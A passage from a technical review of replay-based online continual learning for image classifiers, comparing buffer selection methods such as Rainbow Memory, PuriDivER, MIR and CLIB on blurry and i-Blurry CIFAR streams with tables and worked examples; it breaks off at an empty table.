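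On the 2019 blurred stream with K = 500, GDumb reached 45.8% and both versions of GSS reached 29.6%. Much of that lead may come from the amount of training, since GSS took only one to five gradient steps per batch. In an appendix, Prabhu and colleagues varied the number of passes GDumb makes over its buffer, using disjoint CIFAR-10 tasks and a different network. GDumb scored 28.4% after 8 passes, 37.8% after 32 and 46.4% after 256.

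GDumb is a useful control because it never trains on the stream, so overlap gives it no rehearsal. Prabhu and colleagues report the same 45.8% accuracy for disjoint and blurred CIFAR-10. On a Blurry-10 stream, GDumb's buffer also stops changing early. With K = 500, the quota is 50 images per class, and a minor class supplies 125 images during the first task. If these arrive evenly, the class fills its quota about 40% of the way through the task. Every class is then at quota, so none of the remaining 46,000 images can enter the buffer.

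### Storing examples at even intervals of uncertainty

Rainbow Memory gives classes the same equal quotas but selects the images for them more carefully. Bang and colleagues wanted to store some images that are typical of their class and others that lie near the border with another class. Comparing all pairs of images would take too much computation, so they used the network's uncertainty about each image to estimate where it lies.

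To score an image x, the method makes R altered copies of it, for example with shifted colours, a slant or a blanked-out patch, and classifies each copy. If $S_c$ of the copies come out as class c, the uncertainty is

$$u(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\max_c S_c .$$

If the network classifies eight of ten copies of a frog picture as "frog" and two as "cat", the uncertainty is 0.2. The true label isn't used in the calculation, so if the network classified all ten copies as "cat", the uncertainty would be 0 and the picture would count as typical.

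At the end of each task, the method does the following for every class.

1. Pool the class's stored images with those that arrived during the task.
2. Sort the pool by uncertainty, lowest first.
3. Divide the size of the pool by the quota and keep images at that interval.

Suppose a class has twelve candidates with uncertainties 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a quota of four. The interval is three, so the method keeps the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth candidates, with uncertainties 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. It always keeps the most uncertain candidate.

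The intervals are evenly spaced by uncertainty rank rather than by uncertainty value, so if half the pool has an uncertainty of 0, about half the stored images will too. A random draw from the same pool would have nearly the same mix on average, so the rule mainly guards against an unrepresentative sample. Its advantage should shrink as the quota grows, because large random samples are seldom very unrepresentative.

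Overlap also makes the buffer turn over faster. At M = 10 and K = 500, each update has 175 images to choose from for a class from an earlier task, 50 stored and 125 new. The rule keeps 50 of them, so about 14 of the stored images survive, wherever they fall in the ranking. After four such updates, fewer than one of the 50 images of a task 1 class would still date from task 1. The replacements show the same class, so nothing is lost, and the network trains on more distinct images of it. On a disjoint stream, an old class receives no new images, so its stored set can only shrink.

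Rainbow Memory's stream is blurry, but the method isn't task-free because it updates its buffer at the end of each task. Koh and colleagues showed in 2022 that it performs poorly between those updates. Each update also ranks all the images of the finished task, so even the online version needs access to 10,000 images at that point, twenty times what its buffer holds.

Rainbow Memory's second component is augmentation, which means training on altered versions of the images. It combines CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made sequences of image transformations.

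### Final accuracy at three blur levels

Bang and colleagues compared Rainbow Memory with five earlier methods. Two of them, EWC and the related method RWalk, have no buffer by default, so the researchers added one filled by reservoir sampling. The table gives final accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with K = 500, averaged over three runs with different assignments of classes to tasks.

| Method | Online, M = 0 | M = 10 | M = 30 | Offline, M = 0 | M = 10 | M = 30 |
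|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC with replay | 55.7 | 55.7 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| RWalk with replay | 55.9 | 53.7 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 78.6 | 85.2 |
| iCaRL | 40.7 | 46.0 | 48.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 64.9 |
| GDumb | 50.4 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| BiC | 44.7 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 71.9 |
| Rainbow Memory, no augmentation | 54.1 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 59.5 | 74.6 | 83.9 |
| Rainbow Memory | 66.3 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 61.9 | 76.9 | 85.1 |

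Offline, EWC with replay gains 14.7 points when the overlap rises from 0 to 10%, and 21 points when it rises from 0 to 30%, with standard deviations of 1.3 points or less. It reaches 85.0% at M = 30, not far below the 92.2% that Buzzega and colleagues measured for a network trained on all classes together, although the two set-ups differ.

In the online setting, EWC gains nothing from M = 0 to M = 10 and is about five points higher at M = 30. Rainbow Memory without augmentation gains almost seven points by M = 10 and nothing further by M = 30. But Rainbow Memory's pattern is uncertain, because there were only three runs and its standard deviation is 4.9 points at M = 0 and 6.5 at M = 30.

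### Why overlap helps more when a task can be revisited

An offline learner can use the minor classes' images repeatedly, so the current task in effect gives it a second buffer. The table counts the distinct images, stored and incoming, that a learner with a reservoir of 500 images can train on during the last task.

| M | Images of each class that is major in task 5 | Images of each other class | Ratio |
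|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 62 | 80 to 1 |
| 10 | 4,506 | 186 | 24 to 1 |
| 30 | 3,519 | 433 | 8 to 1 |

Compared with M = 0, a 10% overlap (M = 10) triples the number of images available for each older class, and M = 30 increases it sevenfold. The imbalance that biases a network towards its newest classes also shrinks by a factor of ten.

An online learner receives the same images but may use each only once, while it can replay stored images many times. Bang and colleagues train for 256 epochs. If every epoch goes over a full buffer, that makes 128,000 presentations of stored images per task, compared with 1,000 of images from the eight minor classes at M = 10, so the overlap hardly changes what the network trains on.

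This also explains why, at M = 0, Rainbow Memory with augmentation does worse offline (61.9%) than online (66.3%). Offline training on a disjoint task makes many passes over two classes, whereas most online training uses a balanced buffer. Bang and colleagues address a different question, why their method loses its lead offline. They suggest that the large number of incoming images makes the choice of stored images matter less.

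The offline gains measure more than forgetting. At M = 30 the last task contains 375 images of every older class, so an untrained network could learn all ten classes reasonably well from that task and the buffer. Training such a network for comparison would show how much the earlier tasks contribute, but Bang and colleagues did not include that control.

### Methods that do not gain

iCaRL is the best method offline at M = 0, by a fraction of a point, and loses 8.5 points at M = 10. The likely reason is that it trains old classes on recorded outputs, and in a Blurry-M stream every class is old after the first task, including classes whose main task is still to come. If the implementation treats them that way, the 4,500 images of a major class get their targets from a network that has barely learned that class.

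BiC gains 12 points offline but nothing online. Its correction applies only to new classes, and this stream has none after the first task. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, BiC did so badly at M = 10 that Bang and colleagues removed its distillation loss.

GDumb appears to lose 3.7 points online between M = 0 and M = 10, probably because of a difference in augmentation. It never trains on the stream, so a real drop would be strange. At M = 10 and K = 500, *Rainbow Memory* gives two figures for GDumb, 46.7% in the comparison of blur levels and 49.5% in the comparison of buffer sizes. In a separate test of augmentations, GDumb scores the lower figure without augmentation and the higher one with CutMix, its normal setting. The 50.4% at M = 0 looks like a CutMix result as well. If so, it should be compared with the 49.5%, a negligible difference. GDumb's offline figures are even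 lower, although revisiting a task can't affect it. *Rainbow Memory* doesn't state which augmentation each entry used, so GDumb's row is not evidence that overlap hurts.

### Overlap and the forgetting measure

Bang and colleagues compare blur levels by final accuracy and tabulate forgetting only at M = 10. With K = 500, EWC forgets 16.1 points, GDumb 1.4 and Rainbow Memory without augmentation 1.0. GDumb deserves little credit for its low figure, because its buffer has been frozen since the first task. EWC forgets far more, yet its final accuracy is about six points higher than that of GDumb with CutMix. The full Rainbow Memory scores −0.9, meaning that it classified the earlier tasks' classes slightly more accurately at the end than at any earlier test. Samples of those classes keep arriving as minor classes in later tasks, so a network can keep improving on them.

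Two later papers measured how forgetting changes with M. Both propose a module that corrects the network's bias towards recent classes, and both include plain online experience replay (ER) as a baseline. *CBA* (2023) split CIFAR-10 into five tasks, and its extension, *Dual-CBA* (2024), split CIFAR-100 into ten.

| Stream | K | M | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
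| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0 | 35.2 | 50.3 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10 | 44.2 | 40.3 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 10 | 50.4 | 30.3 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 0 | 21.7 | 33.2 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 10 | 22.7 | 32.3 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 30 | 26.6 | 25.4 | 52.0 |

Both papers average forgetting over all tasks, including the last, so the sum in the final column is the average of the best accuracy the network reached on each task. That sum stays the same or falls slightly as M rises, so the network learned the tasks no better on the blurred stream. Its higher final accuracy comes entirely from forgetting less, which is the most direct evidence that overlap reduces forgetting under replay.

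How much overlap it takes is less clear. A blur level of 10 removes about ten points of forgetting on CIFAR-10 and almost none on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises by one point, which is hardly more than the difference between the two papers' results for the same disjoint baseline, 20.8% and 21.7%. With K = 5,000, accuracy and forgetting at M = 10 are within a tenth of a point of their values at M = 0. The number of images may matter, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. At M = 10, an old class would contribute only five or six to each later task, compared with 125 on CIFAR-10.

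ER gains eight points online at M = 10, whereas EWC with replay gained nothing in the 2021 experiment, probably because the training schedules differ. In *CBA*, each step trains on a batch from the stream together with a batch from the buffer, so examples of old classes in the stream make up a substantial share of the training data. Their share is much smaller under Bang and colleagues' schedule, which makes hundreds of passes over the buffer.

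### Selection and augmentation taken apart

Rainbow Memory's main result is 71.1% on the online Blurry-10 stream with K = 500, 15 points ahead of the next method. That comparison uses CutMix and AutoAugment for Rainbow Memory, only CutMix for GDumb and neither for the other methods. When all the methods use both, EWC rises from 55.6% to 67.5% and RWalk from 53.6% to 67.2%, which cuts the lead to 3.6 points. With K = 1,000, the lead is 1.8 points. BiC is the only method that augmentation does not help at this buffer size; it drops from 42.0% to 38.4%.

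On ImageNet, Rainbow Memory reached 50.1% with augmentation. Without augmentation it reached 38.0%, slightly below the 39.5% for EWC with a reservoir. These results come from single runs, but they provide no evidence that the selection rule helps on its own.

To test the rule, Bang and colleagues replaced it with three others and left the rest of the method unchanged. The "random" rule draws the new buffer from the stored and incoming images together. The "prototype" rule stores the images closest to their class average, as iCaRL does. Accuracy is in percent, at M = 10.

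| Selection rule | K = 200, no augmentation | K = 200, both | K = 1,000, no augmentation | K = 1,000, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.1 | 22.4 | 46.7 | 52.7 |
| Prototype | 34.6 | 26.5 | 48.1 | 29.3 |
| Reservoir | 38.0 | 49.4 | 64.6 | 75.5 |
| Uncertainty | 43.8 | 52.2 | 64.7 | 76.1 |

Without augmentation, uncertainty selection beats a reservoir by 5.8 points at K = 200 but by only 0.1 at K = 1,000, as one would expect if it mostly guards against unlucky draws. The results for the larger buffer are also noisy, with standard deviations of about four points, and elsewhere in the paper the same configuration of Rainbow Memory scores 70.9% instead of 64.7%. With CutMix alone, uncertainty selection leads by 4.6 points at K = 1,000, again within the noise.

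Using a reservoir instead of the random rule makes a much larger difference, adding 14 points at K = 200 and 18 at K = 1,000. The random rule favours recent images, as did the 2019 baseline also called "random".

Even the 5.8 points may not all come from uncertainty. Rainbow Memory also stores exactly 20 images per class, whereas a reservoir of 200 images would typically miss that number by about four in each class. The comparison doesn't include a method that balances the classes but picks images at random within them.

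Later work on disjoint tasks also finds that careful selection helps mainly when the buffer is small. In *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026) choose images that cover two feature spaces, one learned with labels and one without, and get their largest gains with the smallest buffers. The best kind of example to store may also depend on buffer size. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that images close to the class average beat a uniform random choice in small buffers but lost to it in large ones, while GSS showed the opposite pattern. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), storing examples that need the least memorization, or a medium amount, beat random selection at every buffer size, while storing those that need the most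 became more useful as the buffer grew. Rainbow Memory reserves places for the most uncertain images at every buffer size, but these results suggest that a very small buffer could use those places better.

### When some labels are wrong: PuriDivER, 2022

Storing unusual examples is risky if some labels are wrong. A cat labelled "truck" looks unlike the actual trucks, so a rule that selects for variety will tend to store it, and the network will then train on the error repeatedly. *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries* (Bang, Koh and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called PuriDivER that weighs variety against the likelihood that a label is correct.

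Their starting point is that networks fit correctly labelled examples first, so a low loss suggests a correct label. Each example gets the score

$$S = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{loss} \;+\; \alpha\cdot \text{average similarity to stored examples with the same label},$$

and whenever a new example enters a full buffer, the one with the highest score leaves. Similarity is the cosine between feature vectors, restricted to the features that matter most for the labelled class. The weight α equals 0.5 divided by the average loss of the current batch, with an upper limit of 0.5. A low loss therefore counts for more early in training, and variety counts for more later.

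One stored example might have a loss of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.9, so it is probably correct but redundant. Another might have a loss of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, so it is more doubtful but unusual. If the batch loss is 2, then α = 0.25 and the scores are 0.375 and 0.425. The method removes the example with the higher score, which is the unusual one. Once the batch loss has fallen to 1 or below, α = 0.5, the scores are 0.55 and 0.35, and the method removes the redundant one.

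Some mislabelled examples still enter the buffer, so PuriDivER sorts it again during training. It fits two bell curves to the stored examples' losses and treats the low-loss group as correctly labelled. It splits the high-loss group by how confident the network is about each example. For the confident examples, it blends the given label with the network's prediction. For the rest, it drops the label and trains the network only to give the same answer for a lightly and a heavily altered version of the image.

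Bang, Koh and colleagues tested this on blurred CIFAR-10 with K = 500, changing a known share of the labels. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any other class at random, while asymmetric noise replaces it with one particular wrong class more often than with the others. For the comparison, they updated Rainbow Memory's buffer at every batch instead of at the end of each task. DivideMix, an earlier method for noisy labels, uses the same low-loss test and treats suspect images as unlabelled. Final accuracy is in percent.

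| Method | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 54.5 | 39.2 | 28.7 | 40.0 |
| GDumb's sampler | 54.8 | 41.8 | 27.3 | 40.4 |
| Rainbow Memory | 57.1 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.2 |
| Rainbow Memory with DivideMix | 61.3 | 50.9 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| PuriDivER without relabelling or unlabelled training | 61.8 | 55.4 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| PuriDivER | 61.3 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 47.1 |

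PuriDivER's advantage grows with the share of random errors, from nothing at 20% to 17.5 points at 60%. Most of it comes from what the buffer stores. At 60%, PuriDivER without the extra training steps beats plain Rainbow Memory by 13.4 points, and the steps add 5.5. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, training contributes more than storage, 10.2 points against 4.4. With asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, PuriDivER has almost no advantage. If most mislabelled cats are labelled "dog", the network can learn that error as a pattern, and low loss becomes a poor sign of a correct label. On two image collections with real labelling errors, estimated at 20% of labels, PuriDivER led by 2.7 points (WebVision) and 1.4 points (Food-101N).

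The same results include the comparison missing in 2021, between Rainbow Memory and GDumb's sampler, which balances classes without using uncertainty. At 20% noise, GDumb's sampler does no better than a reservoir, and Rainbow Memory does 2.3 points better than GDumb's. Using uncertainty therefore seems to help beyond balancing classes, at least at K = 500 and with imperfect labels.

Too much weight on variety can sharply lower accuracy. With 40% symmetric noise, raising a fixed α from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 30.3%. Bang, Koh and colleagues write that their adaptive α always outperforms fixed values, but their tables contain exceptions. With 40% asymmetric noise, for example, a fixed α of 0.3 reached 49.0% and the adaptive version 47.1%. The adaptive α is still practical because it can be used without knowing the noise rate in advance.

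The low-loss test becomes less reliable with long training, because the network eventually memorises wrong labels too and their losses fall. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) found that this degrades PuriDivER when the model trains for many epochs, and that a version adapted to the problem scored 8.36 points higher on average. PuriDivER also trains on its buffer at the end of each task, so it is no more task-free than Rainbow Memory.

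Wrong labels can also mislead the choice of which stored examples to replay. Some methods replay the examples whose loss an update would raise most, assuming that the network is about to forget them. But for a cat labelled "truck", a rising loss may mean that the network is starting to recognise the cat. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages each example's loss change with those of similar stored examples. Suppose one example's loss would rise by 2.0 while its neighbours' would fall by 0.1, and the neighbours together have four times its weight. The averaged rise is (2.0 − 0.4)/5 = 0.32. With the same weights, an example whose loss would rise by 0.6 while its neighbours' rose by 0.5 gets 0.52 and takes priority. In the paper's experiments, this method raised accuracy and reduced forgetting on image tasks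 with noisy labels. Averaging can't help when the labelling errors are systematic, because the neighbours are then wrong in the same way.

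## Adding new classes to an overlapping stream: i-Blurry and CLIB, 2022

Koh and colleagues built a stream, i-Blurry, in which new classes keep arriving while old ones return, as happens in practice. They found it unrealistic that every class appears during the first task of a Blurry-M stream and that no class ever comes back in a disjoint stream. They tested the learner throughout the i-Blurry stream instead of only at task ends, and proposed a replay method for it called CLIB (Continual Learning for i-Blurry). They also ran ER, GSS, GDumb and several other methods on the same stream with the same buffer size. All of them used CutMix and AutoAugment, which removes the main flaw in Rainbow Memory's comparison.

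### The i-Blurry-N-M split

In an i-Blurry-N-M split, N percent of the classes are disjoint, meaning each appears in only one task. The remaining classes form a Blurry-M stream that runs alongside them. Setting N to 100 gives disjoint tasks, and setting it to 0 gives a Blurry-M stream.

The main experiments use i-Blurry-50-10. On CIFAR-10 with five tasks, five classes are disjoint and five are blurry. If the classes are spread evenly, each task of 10,000 images contains

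- all 5,000 images of one disjoint class,
- 4,500 images of one major blurry class,
- 125 images of each of the other four blurry classes.

The 10 in the name applies only to the blurry half, so 500 of the task's 10,000 images, or 5%, come from other tasks' classes. A disjoint class does not appear in the stream after its task ends, so the learner depends entirely on the buffer to retain it.

The first task introduces six classes, and each later task adds one. The fully blurry stream introduces all ten classes in the first task, and the disjoint stream introduces two per task.

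The proportions in i-Blurry are fixed. *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (Moon, Park and colleagues, 2023) made them random, and *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* still used the random version in 2026.

### Testing at any moment

Let f(n) be the test accuracy after n examples, and suppose a test takes place every Δn examples, k times in all. Anytime accuracy is the average

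$$A_{AUC} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(i\,\Delta n).$$

The formula in the 2022 paper multiplies the sum by Δn, which gives the area under the accuracy curve. Dividing that area by the length of the stream gives the average above. Each test covers the classes seen so far (Seo, Koh and Choi, 2024, *Budgeted Online Continual Learning by Adaptive Layer Freezing and Frequency-based Sampling*).

Suppose each task has 10,000 images and a learner is tested after every 1,000. If it scores 15% on the first nine tests of each task and 60% on the tenth, its average accuracy is 60% when measured only at the end of each task, but 19.5% when measured over the whole stream.

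Rainbow Memory behaves much like this because it does most of its training when a task ends. With K = 500, its online version averaged 61.5% at task ends but 23.0% over the whole stream, while ER averaged 60.2% and 57.5%. Anyone who tested only at task ends would rank Rainbow Memory slightly above ER. The gap is wider with K = 1,000, where Rainbow Memory's 72.3% at task ends beat every method except CLIB, but its anytime accuracy of 26.1% was the lowest by almost 35 points.

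Rainbow Memory's 23.0% is low because of its training schedule, not because it stores the wrong images. Koh and colleagues had already replaced its uncertainty ranking with balanced random selection. GDumb trains a new network whenever a test comes, and the researchers let BiC redo its bias correction at every test, but Rainbow Memory had to wait until the end of the task to train. If it could also train on demand, its score would probably be much higher.

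Training a new network for each test would take a lot of computation, which anytime accuracy doesn't measure. With a test every 100 images, GDumb would have to train 500 networks over the CIFAR-10 stream.

### MIR: replaying what an update would damage

GSS and Rainbow Memory choose which examples to store, whereas maximally interfered retrieval (MIR) fills its buffer by reservoir sampling and chooses which stored examples to replay. In *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) reasoned that an update worsens the model's predictions on some stored examples but leaves its predictions on others unchanged or improves them, so replaying the latter wastes computation.

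1. Take a trial gradient step on the new batch alone, from weights θ to θ′.
2. Draw 50 stored examples at random.
3. Compute each one's rise in loss, ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ).
4. Return to θ and train on the new batch together with the ten examples whose loss rose most.

Suppose the trial step raises the loss on a stored cat image from 0.2 to 1.1 and lowers the loss on a stored truck image from 2.0 to 1.9. MIR gives priority to the cat image, even though the truck image still has the higher loss.

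On disjoint CIFAR-10 tasks in a single pass, MIR raised ER's final accuracy from 27.5% to 29.8% with K = 200, from 33.1% to 40.0% with K = 500, and from 41.3% to 47.6% with K = 1,000. With the largest buffer, forgetting fell from 23.3 to 17.4 points.

MIR has no such advantage over ER on i-Blurry-50-10, where its anytime accuracy is 57.3% and ER's is 57.5%. MIR also trails ER on the disjoint stream in the 2022 experiments, by 76.5% to 77.8%, so overlap doesn't explain the result. The number of updates doesn't obviously explain it either, because MIR still led by seven points when Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues allowed five updates per batch instead of one. The 2022 experiments used heavy augmentation and the Adam optimiser, and either might matter, but neither paper tests this.

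### How CLIB scores and stores examples

CLIB starts from the question of which example to discard when the buffer is full. Its answer is the one that helps training least. The importance of example i is the expected fall in total loss, over the stored examples and the new one, after a gradient step on i alone:

$$H_i = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{j}\Big(\ell_j(\theta) - \ell_j\big(\theta - \nabla \ell_i(\theta)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

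The expectation is over the weights the network passes through during training. Koh and colleagues prove that if a buffer's value is the sum of its examples' separate effects, discarding the example with the lowest importance leaves the best buffer. That assumption ignores redundancy, because two nearly identical images can both score highly even though, after a training step on one, the other adds little.

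Computing H exactly would take a trial step for every example, so CLIB keeps a running estimate. It updates this estimate after each training step as follows.

1. Measure the average loss over the buffer and subtract it from the previous value. This is the actual fall in loss.
2. Average the current scores of the examples in the training batch. This is the predicted fall.
3. Add λ times (actual fall − predicted fall) to the score of every example in the batch, where λ is a small constant.

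If the buffer's average loss falls from 1.20 to 1.15 and the batch's scores average 0.03, the loss fell by 0.02 more than predicted. With λ = 0.1, every example in the batch gains 0.002, whichever of them caused the fall, so the scores separate only over many random batches. If the loss rises, the scores in the batch drop, and the examples outside it move up in the ranking.

This calculation uses the loss on the network's training images. An example may therefore score highly because it helps the network memorise the buffer, even if it doesn't help on new images.

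When an example arrives and the buffer is full, CLIB finds the most common class, counting the new example, and removes that class's least important stored example. It then stores the new example, with an initial importance score equal to the average score of the other stored examples in its class. Suppose the buffer holds three cats with scores of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, two dogs and a frog. If a new frog arrives, CLIB removes the cat with a score of 0.01 and gives the new frog the old frog's score. If a new cat arrives instead, CLIB removes the same cat and gives the new one a score of 0.035, the average of the two remaining cats' scores.

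CLIB puts every incoming example in the buffer, at least briefly, although the theorem allows a new example to be discarded immediately. The "random" rule in the 2019 GSS experiments also admitted every example, and recent images crowded out the old ones. CLIB prevents this by removing examples only from the most common class. Once a disjoint class's task is over, its stored images are removed only to make room for newer classes. On i-Blurry-50-10 with K = 500, each class can have about 83 images during the first task and 50 during the last.

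### Training from the buffer alone

ER takes half of each batch directly from the stream. Near the end of i-Blurry-50-10, the newest disjoint class therefore makes up about 30% of ER's training images, and each earlier disjoint class makes up about 5%. CLIB draws its batches entirely from its balanced buffer, so each of the ten classes makes up about 10% of its training images. Unlike GDumb, CLIB keeps training the same network throughout the stream.

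CLIB also adjusts its learning rate. The ER baseline lowers its rate gradually and resets it to the starting value whenever a new class appears, and Koh and colleagues worried that this jump would disturb what the network had learned. CLIB alternates between a rate about 5% above its base rate and one about 5% below, and records how much the loss falls with each. Once it has ten records for each rate, it compares them with a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. If one rate is significantly better, CLIB moves the base rate in that direction and clears the records. The move is about 5% in the paper's text but about 10% in its pseudocode.

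### Eight methods on one stream

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with i-Blurry-50-10 and K = 500, averaged over three runs. EWC++ is an online version of EWC. Both EWC++ and BiC use a reservoir here. The forgetting column measures the drop for each class instead of each task.

| Method | Anytime accuracy (%) | Average at task ends (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 57.5 | 60.2 | 30.2 |
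| MIR | 57.3 | 61.9 | 27.1 |
| GSS-Greedy | 55.5 | 59.3 | not reported |
| GDumb | 53.2 | 55.3 | 18.8 |
| EWC++ | 57.3 | 60.3 | 28.8 |
| BiC | 58.4 | 61.5 | 22.5 |
| Rainbow Memory, online | 23.0 | 61.5 | 7.0 |
| CLIB | 70.3 | 73.9 | 23.1 |

CLIB leads the next method, BiC, by 11.9 points on CIFAR-10. The paper's text gives 12.67, and it overstates the lead on other datasets too. On CIFAR-100, the text gives 11.5 points and the table 11.1. The discrepancy matters more on the larger TinyImageNet and ImageNet datasets, where the text gives leads of 2.7 and 2.6 points but the table shows 1.1 and 0.75. The 1.1-point lead is about the size of the standard deviations, and the 0.75-point lead comes from a single run, so CLIB's large advantage is established only on the two CIFAR datasets.

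On CIFAR-100, CLIB loses less anytime accuracy than ER when the same data are split into 25 tasks instead of five. CLIB's falls from 46.7% to 43.1%, and ER's from 35.6% to 28.4%.

The table also compares GSS with a true reservoir (ER) on an overlapping stream, which the 2019 experiments did not do. Selecting examples for diverse gradients, as GSS does, gave no benefit on either dataset. GSS scored two points below ER on CIFAR-10, a difference within the noise, and 5.5 points below it on CIFAR-100 (30.1% against 35.6%).

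GDumb's rank depends on the buffer size. With K = 200 its anytime accuracy is 42.5%, about ten points below ER's. With K = 1,000 it reaches 66.6% and overtakes everything except CLIB, since most of the others are at about 61%. This contradicts the paper's statement that CLIB with K = 200 has higher anytime accuracy than every other method with K = 1,000, because CLIB's figure at K = 200 is 64.7%. (The K = 1,000 entries for ER and MIR are identical to the last digit, standard deviations included, so at least one is probably a copying error.)

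Rainbow Memory forgets least largely because its accuracy on each class never gets very high. GDumb's 18.8 points of forgetting are more surprising, since it trains a new model from scratch at each test and no later training can overwrite anything. Its accuracy on a class falls because each new class takes some of the buffer and adds one more possible wrong answer. On the Blurry-10 stream, where no class arrives late, Bang and colleagues measured only 1.4 points of forgetting for GDumb, although they computed it by task. When new classes keep arriving, a good part of the measured forgetting can therefore come from classification getting harder.

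### Which classes the tests cover

Koh and colleagues varied N and M separately on CIFAR-10. The table shows anytime accuracy in percent with K = 500.

| Stream | ER | GDumb | CLIB | CLIB's lead over ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 0, M = 10 (fully blurry) | 53.3 | 45.9 | 68.9 | 15.6 |
| N = 50, M = 10 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 70.3 | 12.8 |
| N = 50, M = 30 | 65.9 | 54.7 | 75.0 | 9.1 |
| N = 50, M = 50 | 68.3 | 53.9 | 75.1 | 6.9 |
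| N = 100 (disjoint) | 77.8 | 65.3 | 78.6 | 0.8 |

ER scores 24.5 points higher on disjoint classes than on fully blurry ones, but this is not strong evidence that overlap hurts. Most of the difference arises because the tests cover only the classes seen so far, which makes early tests on the disjoint stream easier. Random guessing would average about 23% over the disjoint stream, compared with 10% on the fully blurry one.

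GDumb's results give an idea of how much this matters. Stream order affects GDumb only through what the buffer holds at each test, yet its accuracy rises by 19.4 points from the fully blurry stream to the disjoint one, about four fifths of ER's rise. This suggests that overlap explains little of ER's rise, though the difference between the two figures is not a precise measure of its effect, because easier tests may not help both methods equally.

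The accuracy curves fit this explanation. CLIB's accuracy declines late in the i-Blurry stream, but no method's accuracy declines on the fully blurry stream. Koh and colleagues attribute the decline to the arrival of new classes.

Comparing blur levels is safer with N fixed at 50, because new classes then arrive on the same schedule at every M. ER gains 10.8 points from M = 10 to M = 50, while GDumb stays within 1.5 points. Overlap clearly helps ER here, but not necessarily by reducing forgetting. The first task contains 125 images of each minor class at M = 10 and 625 at M = 50. The tests already cover those classes, so some of the gain comes from learning them earlier.

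Final accuracy doesn't have this problem. *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* (Koh, Seo and colleagues, 2023) reports both measures on CIFAR-10 streams in which each class's arrival times follow a bell curve. Wider curves mean more overlap, and a width of zero gives disjoint tasks.

| Width of the curve (standard deviation) | CLIB, anytime | CLIB, final | MIR, anytime | MIR, final |
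|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6 | 56.2 | 71.7 | 56.0 |
| 0.1 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
| 0.25 | 66.4 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 69.2 |
| 0.5 | 69.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 76.4 |

When the stream changes from disjoint tasks to the narrowest curve, anytime accuracy falls by 10.6 points for CLIB and 15.2 for MIR, while final accuracy rises for both. Whether overlap appears to hurt or help therefore depends on which measure is used. Among the overlapping streams, where all classes tend to appear early, the two measures rise together.

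### Why the lead shrinks

CLIB's lead over ER is largest on the fully blurry stream, shrinks as M rises, and almost disappears on disjoint classes. A likely reason is that the reservoir holds few images of the minor classes when M is low. After the first task of an i-Blurry-50 stream, a reservoir of 500 images holds about 6 images of each minor class at M = 10, 19 at M = 30 and 31 at M = 50. A balanced buffer would hold about 83 at each value of M.

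On the disjoint stream, the first task has two equally common classes, so a reservoir holds about 250 images of each and balancing changes almost nothing. The reservoir is imbalanced at the start of later tasks, when it still has few images of the new classes, but ER makes up for this by training directly on the stream.

Koh, Seo and colleagues found a similar pattern on their bell-curve stream. Methods that trained only on a balanced buffer were far ahead early, and reservoir methods caught up as their buffers became more balanced. Because early and late tests count equally, balancing the buffer raises anytime accuracy more than final accuracy.

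### What the importance score adds

Koh and colleagues removed one part of CLIB at a time to find out which matters most. On CIFAR-10 with i-Blurry-50-10, the full method's anytime accuracy is 70.3%. Accuracy drops to 69.7% with ER's learning-rate schedule, to 67.1% when half of each batch comes from the stream, and to 53.8% when a reservoir replaces importance-based storage. They credit the 16.5-point drop to the importance score.

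But switching to a reservoir changes more than the score, because it also removes class balancing and stops new examples from entering the buffer automatically. The second change is especially harmful to a method like CLIB that trains only on its buffer. About 1,000 images into the last task, the stream has delivered about 500 images of the newest disjoint class, and a reservoir holds about six of them. CLIB can train on only those six, whereas ER trains on all 500 as they arrive. This probably explains why CLIB with a reservoir does worse than ER, which also uses a reservoir.

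The comparison that would isolate importance keeps the balancing and removes only the score. Koh, Seo and colleagues ran something close to it a year later. The baseline for their own method stores examples with GDumb's class-balancing sampler, trains only on the buffer, and uses no importance score. On the bell-curve stream with a width of 0.1, the results in percent were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, anytime | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-100, anytime | CIFAR-100, final |
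|---|---|---|---|---|
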